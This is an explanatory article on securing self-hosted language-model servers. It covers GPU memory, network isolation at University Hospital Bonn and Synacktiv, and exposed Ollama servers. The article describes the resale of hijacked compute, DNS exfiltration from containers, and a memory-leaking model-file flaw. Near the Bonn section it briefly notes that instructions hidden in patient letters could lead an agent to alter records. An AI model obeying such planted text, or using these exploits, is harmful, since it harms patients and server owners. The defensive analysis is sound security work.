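# Securing the infrastructure of self-hosted AI models: GPUs, networks, model weights and logs

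## What a self-hosted model runs on and what attackers want from it

A self-hosted model is an AI model that an organisation runs on machines it controls, whether it owns or rents them. The alternative is to send questions over the internet to another company's service. A large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Securing a self-hosted model means protecting those GPUs, the networks around them, the files that hold the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and the system's logs.

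Self-hosting is common. Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, studied hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and found that 63% of organisations hosted models themselves (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Wiz treats its figures as lower bounds, and because they describe cloud environments, they probably miss servers on companies' own premises. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* also reports that 90% of environments run self-hosted AI software, but that software need not include a model.

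Organizations usually host their own models to keep data in-house. Hospitals in many countries do not let staff put clinical records into outside services, according to Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, and a model inside the hospital's network avoids this problem. Cost is a less reliable reason. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron through four weeks with Anthropic's hosted Claude and four weeks with a model on the company's GPUs. Self-hosting was 40.1% cheaper if other work shared the GPUs, but 43.8% more expensive if the company reserved them. It also freed the developer from the vendor's rate limits, but 74.9% of the code changes in the self-hosted weeks were repairs, compared with 45.9% in the Claude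 weeks. The study covered only one developer, so these results may not apply to others.

Self-hosting also narrows the choice of model. Closed models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are available only through services run by their makers or their makers' cloud partners, so most organisations that self-host use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some then train it further on their own data. Laboratories that keep their weights secret also self-host, and they have more to lose from an attack.

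### The path of a request

Suppose an employee types a question into a chat page on the company intranet. The text travels over an encrypted connection to the gateway, a program that checks who is asking and enforces limits on use. The gateway often also holds keys for its users and for the outside services it calls. It passes the request to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights onto the GPUs and computes answers.

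Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces what happens there in the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source engine. The engine's front end splits the text into tokens, attaches an identifier and sends the request to the copy of the engine with the least work waiting. A scheduler picks requests for the next step and reserves GPU memory for them. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Each later pass, called decode, adds one more token. The engine stops generating when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit, and the finished text goes back through the gateway to the employee's screen.

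Decode would be far too slow without the KV cache. For each token, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the layer uses again when it processes every later token. The engine keeps them in GPU memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

To save time, the vLLM engine joins requests from different users into one long sequence and runs them through the GPU together, with masks that stop one person's tokens from drawing on another's. A finished request's cache stays in memory until the engine needs the space, and the engine reuses the old entries if a new prompt opens with the same text. Only software bookkeeping separates one user's data from another's inside the GPU. The cache is not readable text, but someone who obtains it may be able to reconstruct the prompt. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in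 its review of 120 studies of model services. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes newer systems that keep the cache after the request has ended and can move it to other machines, ordinary memory or disks.

Several other systems sit beside this path:

- The weight store is the disk or file server from which the engine reads the weights when it starts.
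- The container host is the machine underneath. It runs the engine inside a container, a packaged program isolated from its neighbours that still shares the host's operating system kernel.
- Administrators use the management network to log in, install updates and restart machines. Whoever controls it can usually control everything else.
- The monitoring system collects telemetry, meaning measurements and event records such as GPU load, response times and errors. It may collect the prompts too.

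### Why a large model needs several GPUs

A parameter is a single weight. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights alone takes two H100s.

Then comes the cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, worked out its size for Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta that has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers:

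2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

One request of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore adds 42 GB. Two 80 GB GPUs have 20 GB left once the weights are loaded. That is enough for about 61,000 tokens across all users, and fewer once the engine sets aside working memory. Li and colleagues estimate that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens need close to 1 TiB (1.1 trillion bytes) for the cache alone, which is more than thirteen such GPUs can hold.

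Operators can shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, but the largest open models are still large. Peng and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, in a 4-bit format. It still took about 465 GB and four of Nvidia's newer GPUs.

Engines usually split a model by giving each GPU in a machine a slice of every layer. If the model doesn't fit on one machine, they put different layers on different machines. Either way, the GPUs must exchange intermediate results for every token they produce, so the links between them carry data derived from users' prompts. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that traffic between machines is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network.

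### What there is to steal or break

Computing time is the easiest asset to turn into money. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced a marketplace that sold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Thieves can also use the model themselves. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators hijacked the company's decoy servers between March and May 2026 to drive hacking tools, two of them autonomous. The owner of a real server would pay for the electricity used in such an attack.

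Attackers also want prompts and answers. People paste source code, contracts and medical histories into chat windows, and the system may keep copies long after the conversation. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in five countries, tells operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors so that they can spot an attack. But each log is another copy to protect. Nowak and colleagues therefore treat chat histories and server logs as assets that need their own access rules and retention limits.

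Credentials, the third asset, are mostly useful for reaching other systems and data. They include the gateway's keys, administrators' passwords and any credentials the model uses to open files or query databases. Many models now make these connections through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Cohen and Fogel found that by late January 2026, probes for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic on their decoys, which suggests that many attackers care less about the model than about what it connects to.

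The remaining target is the model's weights, a digital artifact that a thief can copy whole. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with a laboratory's know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A few hundred gigabytes of weights may have taken years of research and a very large computing bill to produce.

Harm to any of these assets is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or of more than one of them. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, so a leaked prompt log breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. It fails if an intruder changes the answers that a doctor reads, even if no secret gets out. Availability means that something works when its users need it. On the two-GPU system above, a single 61,000-token prompt would disrupt availability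 by filling the free cache and leaving everyone else waiting. NIST, the US standards agency, organises its planned security controls for AI around the same three properties, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* mentions model weights among the components to cover. So far the project has produced a concept paper and a discussion outline.

How much each of these properties matters for weights depends on where the model came from. An attacker gains little by stealing an open-weight model from a hospital, since the same files are free to download. But an attacker who swaps the files can change how the model behaves, and some file formats can carry code that runs when the engine loads them. The hospital therefore needs to check that its copy is the one the developer released, which it can do by comparing checksums (short fingerprints computed from the files).

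A proprietary model needs the same check, and its weights must also be kept secret. This is also true of an open model that its operator has trained further on private data. Models memorise some of their training data, and Zhou and colleagues judge the data used in further training more likely to leak than the original training data, because the dataset is small and repetitive. A hospital that trains an open model on its own patient letters therefore needs to keep the new weights secret, since anyone who stole them might be able to recover parts of the letters.

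### Who attacks

The least selective attackers scan the whole internet for servers that answer without a password. Public services such as Shodan and Censys already catalogue internet-connected machines, so attackers need to do little searching themselves. Cohen and Fogel recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. That traffic is hard to dismiss, but attempts on decoys are weak evidence of how many real servers were compromised, and the researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells protection against such attacks.

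Organised criminals run the same scans as a business. In the operation that Cohen and Fogel describe, bots found exposed servers. A second set of machines tested the servers, typically two to eight hours later, and the marketplace sold access to them. Other criminals may want data for extortion, or a foothold in the rest of the company's network.

Insiders already have logins, and an administrator who can restart the engine can often read its memory or copy the weight files. An internet-facing firewall doesn't prevent this. The NSA guidance recommends giving only a few people access to the weights and requiring two of them to act together.

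When several customers or departments share GPUs, other users of the same machine are a danger. They may escape their container or infer something about another user's prompts from how quickly the engine responds. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper that proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, adds that the weights could be accessible to neighbouring virtual machines and to GPUs on the same interconnect that are not used for the job. It also considers an attacker with physical access to the server, who could attach a device that records traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

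States can combine all of these routes, and they have the patience to recruit an insider or tamper with equipment. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded attackers by their resources and set out five matching levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Few operators need to defend against all of them at the top level. A laboratory with secret weights has to plan for every kind of attacker, but a hospital with a free model should worry first about scanners, extortionists and its own staff.

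Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a model service: between users and the interface, between tenants, between trusted instructions and untrusted content inside a prompt, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its suppliers. Running the model in-house removes only the boundary between customer and provider. The others remain wherever they applied before, and the organisation's own staff take over the work of guarding them, much of which the provider used to do.

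The suppliers are the least visible of these. A local deployment still depends on open-source components, container images and model-loading code from elsewhere, and Nowak and colleagues warn that a flaw or planted backdoor in any of them can leak data from a server the hospital owns. SiliconANGLE reported that in the Wiz study, 68% of the organisations that hosted their own models got them at least partly through third-party software, and 18% got them only that way. In such an organisation, a model can be running on the GPUs because a software supplier bundled it, even though nobody on the staff chose it.

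## A hospital's isolated server: network design at University Hospital Bonn

University Hospital Bonn built its language-model server on the assumption that an attacker would one day control part of it, for example through a backdoor in a software library or by breaking into the chat page. Nowak and colleagues, who designed the system, wanted a network in which a compromised program might read patient data but could not send it anywhere.

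The system runs on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. In July 2025 it ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights would have needed 1,342 GB, but the team used a quantised (less precise) copy. Their method, activation-aware weight quantisation, usually stores each weight in 4 bits, which would reduce the model to about 336 GB. Because all eight GPUs are in the same machine, the intermediate results they exchange never cross a network.

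The software runs in containers managed by Docker. Nginx, a web server, receives requests and controls who may connect. Open WebUI provides the chat page and the user accounts. Together, Nginx and Open WebUI act as a gateway. vLLM runs the model. Prometheus collects measurements such as response times, and Grafana draws them as charts. The team has published the package so that other hospitals can copy it.

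### Three zones and a firewall

Network segmentation means dividing a network into zones and limiting the traffic between them, so that a break-in in one zone does not open the others. The Bonn server has three:

- The ingress zone holds the Nginx proxy, which is the only part that users' browsers can reach. It accepts connections from the hospital intranet and from nowhere else. Staff who are off site come in through the hospital's VPN.
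- The internal zone holds Open WebUI and vLLM. Most networks have a router to which machines send anything addressed elsewhere. This one has none, so a program inside it can talk to its neighbours but not to the internet.
- The egress zone is optional. It holds narrow proxies, which the team calls airlocks, to the few other hospital systems that the server needs.

University Hospital Bonn keeps its staff accounts in a central directory, and Open WebUI has to check each login against it using LDAP, the standard protocol for such directories. A small proxy carries only these checks. The firewall lets the proxy contact the directory at a fixed private address and port, and drops anything it sends elsewhere. The proxy also verifies the directory's certificate, so another machine that took over the address could not impersonate the directory.

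The host machine's firewall blocks outbound traffic from all the containers by default. It covers both IPv4 and IPv6, since an operator who filters only IPv4 leaves IPv6 open. The team wrote the rules for forwarded traffic, meaning packets that the host passes along on behalf of containers. This is easy to get wrong with ufw, a simple firewall tool that comes with Ubuntu and Debian. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that Docker diverts traffic for a container's published port before ufw's rules apply, so an administrator could block a port in ufw and find it still open.

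The missing route and the firewall both help isolate the internal zone from the internet, and having both guards against mistakes. Microsoft tells customers of its managed container service that a private cluster behind a firewall is only as secure as the firewall's rules, since one wrong rule may let data out. At Bonn, a wrong firewall rule would still leave the internal zone without a route to the internet.

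### What a compromised program could do

Suppose that an update to one of vLLM's libraries contains code that copies prompts. Inside the engine's container, this code can read every question that staff send. It then tries to contact its author's server, but the internal network has no route to that address. If somebody had added one by accident, the host firewall would drop the packets. Nowak and colleagues rely on the same two barriers against model files that carry hidden code. The barriers protect confidentiality but not integrity or availability, so the malicious code would keep running and could alter answers or crash the engine.

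An attack on the chat page is harder to contain because it can involve staff members' browsers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in Open WebUI's Direct Connections feature, which lets users add outside model servers. If a user added a malicious server, it could run scripts in that user's browser, steal the login token and take over the account. By also using another feature, the attacker could then run code on the server behind the chat page. Direct Connections is off by default, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025) lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.6.35. The advisory appeared four months after Bonn's pilot, so the version of Open WebUI that the hospital ran in July 2025 probably had the flaw.

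An intruder who managed to run code at Bonn would be in a container with reduced privileges, on a network with no outbound access. But the first stage of the attack happens in the employee's browser, which is outside all three zones. If that computer can reach the internet, a script in the browser can fetch the employee's chats and send them to an outside server, while the traffic through the AI server's firewall would look like a normal visit to the chat page. Nowak and colleagues list a hardened reverse proxy among their defences against attacks on the frontend. Such a proxy can reduce this risk if administrators configure it to send browsers a list of the sites the page may contact.

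Egress rules are also limited because they block only connections that the containers open. Replies to connections from the intranet have to get through, or nobody could use the chat. An attacker who controls a PC in the hospital could therefore request other people's chats from a compromised frontend and receive them as an ordinary web page. This makes the design much stronger against a remote attacker with no foothold in the hospital than against an insider.

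The server also holds secrets that an intruder could use elsewhere, such as the private key for its encrypted connections and its credentials for the staff directory. The containers receive these secrets in memory rather than from files on disk, so someone who obtains the disk or a backup should not find them there. The team also mounted selected folders read-only and restricted where programs may write, which leaves an intruder fewer places to search for secrets or hide a program. These measures do not protect a secret from someone who controls the program using it. For example, the chat frontend normally handles each employee's password during LDAP logins, so an intruder who controls the frontend could capture those passwords.

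An intruder who controlled the frontend might also try to smuggle data out through the login proxy, but pinning would let the data get only as far as the directory server. The intruder could still use the proxy to guess passwords, and could get data out through it if the directory server were also compromised.

### Testing the isolation

An operator can't tell from the chat page whether a server is isolated. Open WebUI has an offline mode, but according to a community tutorial in its documentation, this stops only certain downloads and update checks. It doesn't block outbound connections, and a chat that works without the internet doesn't prove that the network is closed. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, the engine by default sends its developers anonymous data such as the type and number of GPUs, the software version and the kind of model. Its code repeats a report every 10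 minutes. The reports contain no prompts and operators can turn them off, but an operator who didn't know about them could run a supposedly private server that contacted the internet all day.

Nowak and colleagues wrote automated tests that try to break the isolation, and the system passed all of them. Some tests run inside the containers and try to reach public addresses by ping and by HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web pages. They pass only if every attempt fails. Other tests check that the host's firewall rules exactly match the expected set, including the pinned addresses and ports. They also check that the Nginx proxy rejects connections from unlisted sources and requires a recent version of encryption, that each container is attached only to its intended networks, and that the host has no unexpected open ports.

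The team intends the tests to be repeated after updates, and a Docker flaw from the month of the pilot shows why. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-54410* (2025) concerns Docker versions before 28.0.0 on machines that use firewalld, a program that manages firewall rules. When firewalld reloaded, Docker failed to restore the rules that separated its networks, so containers on different networks could reach each other's ports without any administrator changing a rule. Ubuntu rates the flaw as low severity, and networks marked "internal" stayed protected, but other zones could have lost their separation a day after the machine passed every test.

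For this reason the Bonn system also monitors its isolation while it runs. If a forbidden connection to the outside becomes possible, it shuts the containers down without waiting for data to leave, although some could escape before the monitor detects the gap. This protection can reduce availability, since one wrong firewall change can take the chat offline for everyone. That seems a reasonable trade for a tool that helps with text and makes no clinical decisions by itself.

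The published list of outbound tests includes ping and HTTPS but not DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. OSV's *GHSA-mq39-4gv4-mvpx* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Docker networks marked "internal" could still forward DNS lookups to outside servers if the host ran its own local lookup service, as many Linux machines do. A compromised container could send data out by hiding it in lookups for a domain whose name server the attacker ran.

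Bonn's rules for forwarded traffic would probably not have stopped this leak, because Docker sent the lookups from the host, not the container. Docker had fixed the flaw in version 25.0.5 by March 2024, more than a year before the pilot, so an up-to-date server would not have had it. Still, testing whether each container can look up an outside name would take little effort and would catch a similar fault in future.

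### The approvals and the pilot

Five bodies within the hospital had to agree before patient records could go onto the server, even though it was isolated. Some of their conditions changed how the system works.

The board of directors approved the service's funding and operation. The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the data flows and safeguards, and required the hospital to delete chats after 30 days at most. The limit reduces how much a thief can find, but if the hospital discovered a break-in two months late, the chats from the time of the attack would already be deleted.

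The information security officer required a document on the software, its access controls and its security measures, and carried out a live audit. The works council, which represents employees in German workplaces, agreed to the system on two conditions: the hospital may not collect usage statistics to monitor employees, and nobody has to use it. The first condition may limit what security staff can see. A sudden jump in one account's activity can be a sign of a stolen password, but staff would need some record of each user's activity to notice it.

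The compliance department concluded that the hospital was a "deployer" of AI under the EU's AI Act, not a "provider", so its duties concerned human oversight, transparency and user training. Staff must complete a course before they get access. Those who complete it join a group in the staff directory, and Open WebUI lets in only members of that group.

With these approvals, the hospital may process patient records without first removing names and other identifying details. The service is now open to the hospital's more than 10,000 employees.

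In the much smaller pilot, 22 radiologists could use the model in their daily work for one week in July 2025. The busiest hour had 40 requests, and the server never handled more than two at once. The monitor detected no external connection, but this is weak evidence of security. A quiet week doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attack, and the monitor can detect only the kinds of connection it looks for.

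The automated tests are better evidence because they tried to connect out of the isolated network. But the same team designed the defences and the tests, so the tests could easily miss a route that the team overlooked in the design. The live audit came closest to an outside check, but the officer who carried it out acts for the same hospital. A penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in, would be more convincing. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the short duration and the restriction to one hospital, but they raise these points about the clinical results.

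### Synacktiv's server with no network

All the containers on the Bonn server share the host's kernel, which also applies the firewall rules. An attacker who escaped from a container and took control of the host could delete those rules, and the missing route would no longer stop them. Removing privileges from the containers makes an escape harder. A second firewall on separate hardware would still work even after an escape.

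Synacktiv, a French security company, had the same concern about confidential data but made different choices. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a machine that has room for four GPUs but was initially bought with one 96 GB card. It runs gpt-oss-120b on llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine.

The container that runs the engine has no network connection. Requests reach the engine through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Ordinary file permissions control which programs can open the socket. Nginx runs on the host and passes requests to the socket. It listens only on an address that other computers can't reach, so staff must first log in to the server over SSH, an encrypted remote connection, through an intermediate machine that checks their identity.

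This removes several of the risks at Bonn. A container without a network can't leak data through DNS, and its isolation doesn't depend on firewall rules. Since SSH handles the logins, the engine doesn't need a proxy to a staff directory. Senges calls the result air-gapped, but that applies only to the container, because staff reach the server over the company network.

Nginx also forwards only a short list of request types (11 combinations of method and path in the example configuration) and rejects the rest. Synacktiv had reason to be cautious because llama.cpp once had a monitoring function that revealed the full text of users' prompts to anyone who requested it.

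The two servers also differ in what a program could do if it broke out of its container. By default, the administrator account inside a Docker container is also the administrator of the host. Bonn uses Docker but removes privileges from the containers. Synacktiv uses Podman, a similar program that can run without administrator rights, and runs the engine under an identity on the host that has fewer rights than the account that started it. AppArmor, a Linux security feature, also restricts the engine to the files and devices it needs and logs attempts to use others.

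Synacktiv gives each team its own GPU. A GPU can serve four users at once, each with a separate portion of the KV cache. Bonn couldn't have divided its GPUs this way with DeepSeek-R1, because two copies of the 336 GB model would not fit into 640 GB of GPU memory.

Synacktiv found a weak point in Nvidia's software that remained even with separate GPUs. CUDA, the standard system for running calculations on Nvidia GPUs, needs a driver component that manages memory for all the GPUs in a machine. Every team's container would have had access to this component, and a flaw in it might have exposed one team's data to another. The company therefore switched to Vulkan, which doesn't need it. In the company's benchmarks, CUDA was 2 to 9% faster than Vulkan at processing prompts and almost exactly as fast at generating text.

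Synacktiv could be this strict partly because its server does less. The first version stores no data and has no document search, agents or connections to other systems. Senges expects adding these features to raise new security questions. Bonn already stores chats and links to the staff directory, and it would be hard to ask thousands of hospital employees to open an SSH connection before correcting a report. However, Senges describes no counterpart to Bonn's automated tests or automatic shutdown. A container with no network needs less testing, but changing one line of its configuration could later connect it to one.

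Nowak and colleagues also plan to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on Bonn's isolated server. They argue that an agent confined to the hospital's own databases works with trusted data, which lowers the risk that someone will hijack it with instructions hidden in a text. But hospital databases also contain letters from outside doctors and messages from patients, so an attacker might still get such a text to the agent. The egress rules would then stop the agent from sending data to the internet, but not from changing records it has permission to edit.

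Neither design solves the shared-kernel problem. Senges acknowledges this and adds that the containers still share one Nvidia control device and that nobody at Synacktiv could inspect the Vulkan driver's source code. The company considered virtual machines, which each have their own kernel and would have separated the teams more strongly. It rejected them because they would have run more slowly and made upgrades and management harder, and it judged the risk acceptable on an isolated network.

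## Ollama servers left open to the internet

Synacktiv gave its engine no network connection, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models with a few commands, is almost as private by default. But changing one setting can expose it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Security researchers keep finding thousands of Ollama servers exposed this way.

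### How a program for one computer becomes public

A program that takes requests over a network listens at an address and a port, a number that identifies which program a message is for. The address 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, always refers to the machine itself, so a program that listens only there receives nothing from other computers. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts requests sent to any of the machine's addresses, including a public one.

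When installed directly, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 (localhost), port 11434, by default, according to its *FAQ*. The owner can change the address through the OLLAMA_HOST setting. The *FAQ* explains how to do this on macOS, Linux and Windows and lists no different default for any of them. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, also gives localhost as the default, but *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the data-security company Cyera, gives 0.0.0.0.

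The container version works differently. The command on Ollama's *Docker* page publishes port 11434, so Docker forwards outside requests for that port into the container. Because the command doesn't name an address, the port is available on all the host's addresses, according to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*. Docker calls this "insecure by default". Cyera's description therefore fits someone who follows the container instructions, but not someone who installs Ollama directly.

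A server that listens on every address isn't always reachable from the internet, because home routers and most company networks normally block outside connections. But a rented cloud server often has a public address, so a firewall may be the only thing blocking those connections, and Docker bypasses the firewall if it is ufw.

A server can also become public while Ollama still listens only on localhost. Ollama's FAQ shows how to put Nginx or a tunnelling service such as ngrok in front of Ollama, but none of the examples adds a login.

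According to Ollama's *Authentication* page, local requests need no authentication. That is reasonable for a program that only its owner can reach. Ollama's user accounts are for services on ollama.com, such as running models in its cloud or publishing them. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the maintainers have made clear they don't plan to add a login.

Once the port is public, anyone can list the models and use them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that they can also copy models, download new ones onto the server or create their own. LeakIX adds that visitors to some servers could take weights the owner had trained further.

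### Why the counts disagree

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries, though these were never all online at once. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. This persistent group of about 23,000 hosts better indicates how many servers an attacker can count on finding.

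Other counts range from about 1,100 to 300,000. The lowest comes from Cisco, which found 1,139 servers in September 2025 by searching Shodan's catalogue instead of scanning the internet itself. Cisco looked for machines that used Ollama's usual port and included the program's name in their replies, so it missed any that Shodan hadn't found or had labelled wrongly.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a blog post, reports over 25,000 results from the same query in April 2026. The post argues that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama, but that this can't explain a 22-fold rise. That may be right, but the two counts don't show how much the number of exposed servers actually grew.

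Later and earlier counts don't form a trend either. LeakIX found 12,269 servers in February 2026, and the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a scan on 10 November. Cyera's estimate of about 300,000 is the highest, but the company doesn't explain in its advisory how it reached that figure or what period it covers. Nearly all these counts come from companies that sell security products and have little reason to prefer a low number.

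A server that can be found can't always be used. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports a 2026 test by the security company Intruder, which searched public logs of encryption certificates for web addresses that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Intruder found more than 5,200 Ollama servers this way. It sent the word "Hello" to those that listed a model, and 1,652 answered, or 31% of all the Ollama servers found.

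The rest may also have been insecure. A server that returns its list of models has already answered a request without a login, so some of them may have failed to answer a prompt only because they were overloaded or could not load the model.

Marr sees an upward trend from Cisco's 18% to Intruder's 31%, but the percentages are shares of different groups of servers. Cisco counted all 1,139 servers in its study, of which 214 answered and the rest had no model running. Intruder sent prompts only to servers that listed a model. Cisco warns that a stranger could load a model onto an empty server and use it.

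In September, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported the results of the Mysterium VPN scan, which covered more than Ollama. The scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where an AI program takes requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the server responds with anything else. The other 98% didn't necessarily let everyone in, because many programs have their own login page, which a check for HTTP gates may not count. Intruder, for example, found more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers on the internet, and only 24 had no authentication.

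Over 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's study advertised tool calling, which lets a model generate requests for actions such as running a program or fetching a file. SentinelLABS considers this, combined with missing logins, the most severe risk it found. But Ollama's list of capabilities describes the model, and the program that calls Ollama has to carry out the action, so many of these servers may have no tools connected to them, although an attacker can supply their own.

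### What strangers do with the access

Rapid7 examined the model lists of the 7,675 servers in its dataset and found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (54.8%). According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers listed models with names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. Another sign, on 1,817 servers, was a model from a bare numeric address. An owner who keeps models on another private machine could cause the second sign, and a researcher's scan could also leave markers. Even so, the lists suggest that outsiders changed many of these servers.

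Some thieves resell the computing time they steal. In Operation Bizarre Bazaar, access was sold through an online marketplace. Machines that checked servers for the marketplace tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and tested the quality of their answers. Cohen and Fogel traced the marketplace to someone who uses the name Hecker. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. However, several groups attacked their decoys, not only this business. It is also unclear how much of the access came from open Ollama servers, because the marketplace also sold access to commercial providers.

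Strangers who use an open server can run up the owner's electricity bill, and they might also be able to use the owner's cloud account without knowing the password. Ollama can pass requests to larger models in its cloud, and once the owner has signed in, it authenticates those requests automatically. Intruder found 518 models on open servers that were actually connections to well-known models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, an Italian account of Rapid7's scan, also mentions possible abuse of cloud credits.

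In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes four sessions on 12 and 14 June, totalling about 15 hours. The tool identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and searched captured files for passwords. For each step, the tool gave the model a narrow task and required an answer in a fixed format that other software could read. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and a separate program decided whether they had worked.

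The tool requested seven models by name from the server. Three were commercial models that Ollama doesn't offer under those names, so Clark concludes that the developer had redirected the tool from a paid service to a free one. Three of the other four had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests that even a modest server can be worth hijacking.

All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice applications that the developer had set up. Clark says the purpose is unclear and might have been legitimate, although taking the computing time was not. The developer added some stages and rewrote others during the first day, so Sysdig probably saw the tool before it was finished. Zenity Labs had already recorded a similar case in March, when someone connected one of its Ollama decoys to HexStrike AI, a package of more than 150 hacking tools. In both cases the attacker supplied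 the tools and used the server only for its model.

Sysdig could study the tool because every request included the tool's full instructions. An ordinary owner would probably have noticed only a busy GPU. Marr notes that Ollama doesn't store messages directly, and Clark adds that an owner who has left a server open is unlikely to be monitoring it.

### The memory leak

Until February 2026, a stranger could also steal other users' prompts from an open server through CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in how Ollama read model files. Ollama uses the GGUF format for weights, and a GGUF file records the size of each block of numbers it contains. Ollama did not check the recorded size against the actual data. If the size was too large, the program read past the end of the memory holding the data and into whatever was stored next to it.

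Ollama then saved the data it had read in a new model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* explains that an attacker could use Ollama's upload function to send this model to another server, and that neither creating nor uploading a model required a login.

The stolen memory could include prompts, answers, system prompts (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) and environment variables (settings that often contain passwords or keys for other services). Cyera lists "conversation history across all users" among the possible losses, but an attacker could get only what was in memory at that moment. The attacker could keep trying as new conversations came in, so the fact that Ollama doesn't store chats was little protection.

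*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix, in version 0.17.1, to 25 February 2026. Cyera disclosed the flaw 69 days later, on 5 May. A delay like this is meant to let owners update before attackers learn about a flaw. But Ollama's code is public, so attackers could have found the flaw by studying the fix, and owners who didn't know about it had little reason to update quickly.

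Many servers would not have updated by themselves, because on Linux, which most internet servers use, the owner has to run the Ollama installer again to get a new version. Ollama downloads new versions automatically on macOS and Windows, but on 10 May NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn automatic updates off because the updater had unpatched flaws.

Cyera estimated that there were 300,000 Ollama servers on the internet, including those that already had the fix. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* treats that estimate as the number of vulnerable servers, but fewer were at risk.

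### Remedies and their gaps

An owner who uses Ollama on only one machine should let it listen only on localhost. If Ollama runs in a Docker container, the owner can publish its port to 127.0.0.1 or make that address Docker's default for published ports. Docker warns that in versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same network switch could still reach a port published this way. The changed default doesn't apply to Swarm, Docker's system for running containers on several machines. Even with these settings, other programs and users on the computer can use Ollama without a password, and a proxy or tunnel can expose it to the internet.

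A team that shares a server can block outside traffic with a firewall. A firewall on separate equipment, or one that the cloud provider runs, avoids the conflict between Docker and ufw. But everyone inside the network still has full access, including an intruder who controls one office PC.

Cyera and Clark both recommend adding a proxy that makes users log in. The proxy works only if Ollama refuses all other connections, since visitors could otherwise bypass it. A login also doesn't limit what users can do, so any employee could delete a model or, on an old version of Ollama, exploit the memory leak. A short list of permitted requests, like the one on Synacktiv's server, would prevent much of this, because people who only chat don't need to create or upload models.

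Updating Ollama fixes the memory leak but doesn't add a login. Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet while running an old version to assume that any keys in memory have leaked and to replace them. Nothing can be done about prompts that have already leaked. A default-deny network like Bonn's could have stopped Ollama from uploading the stolen data, but blocking outgoing connections alone wouldn't keep strangers from using the model.

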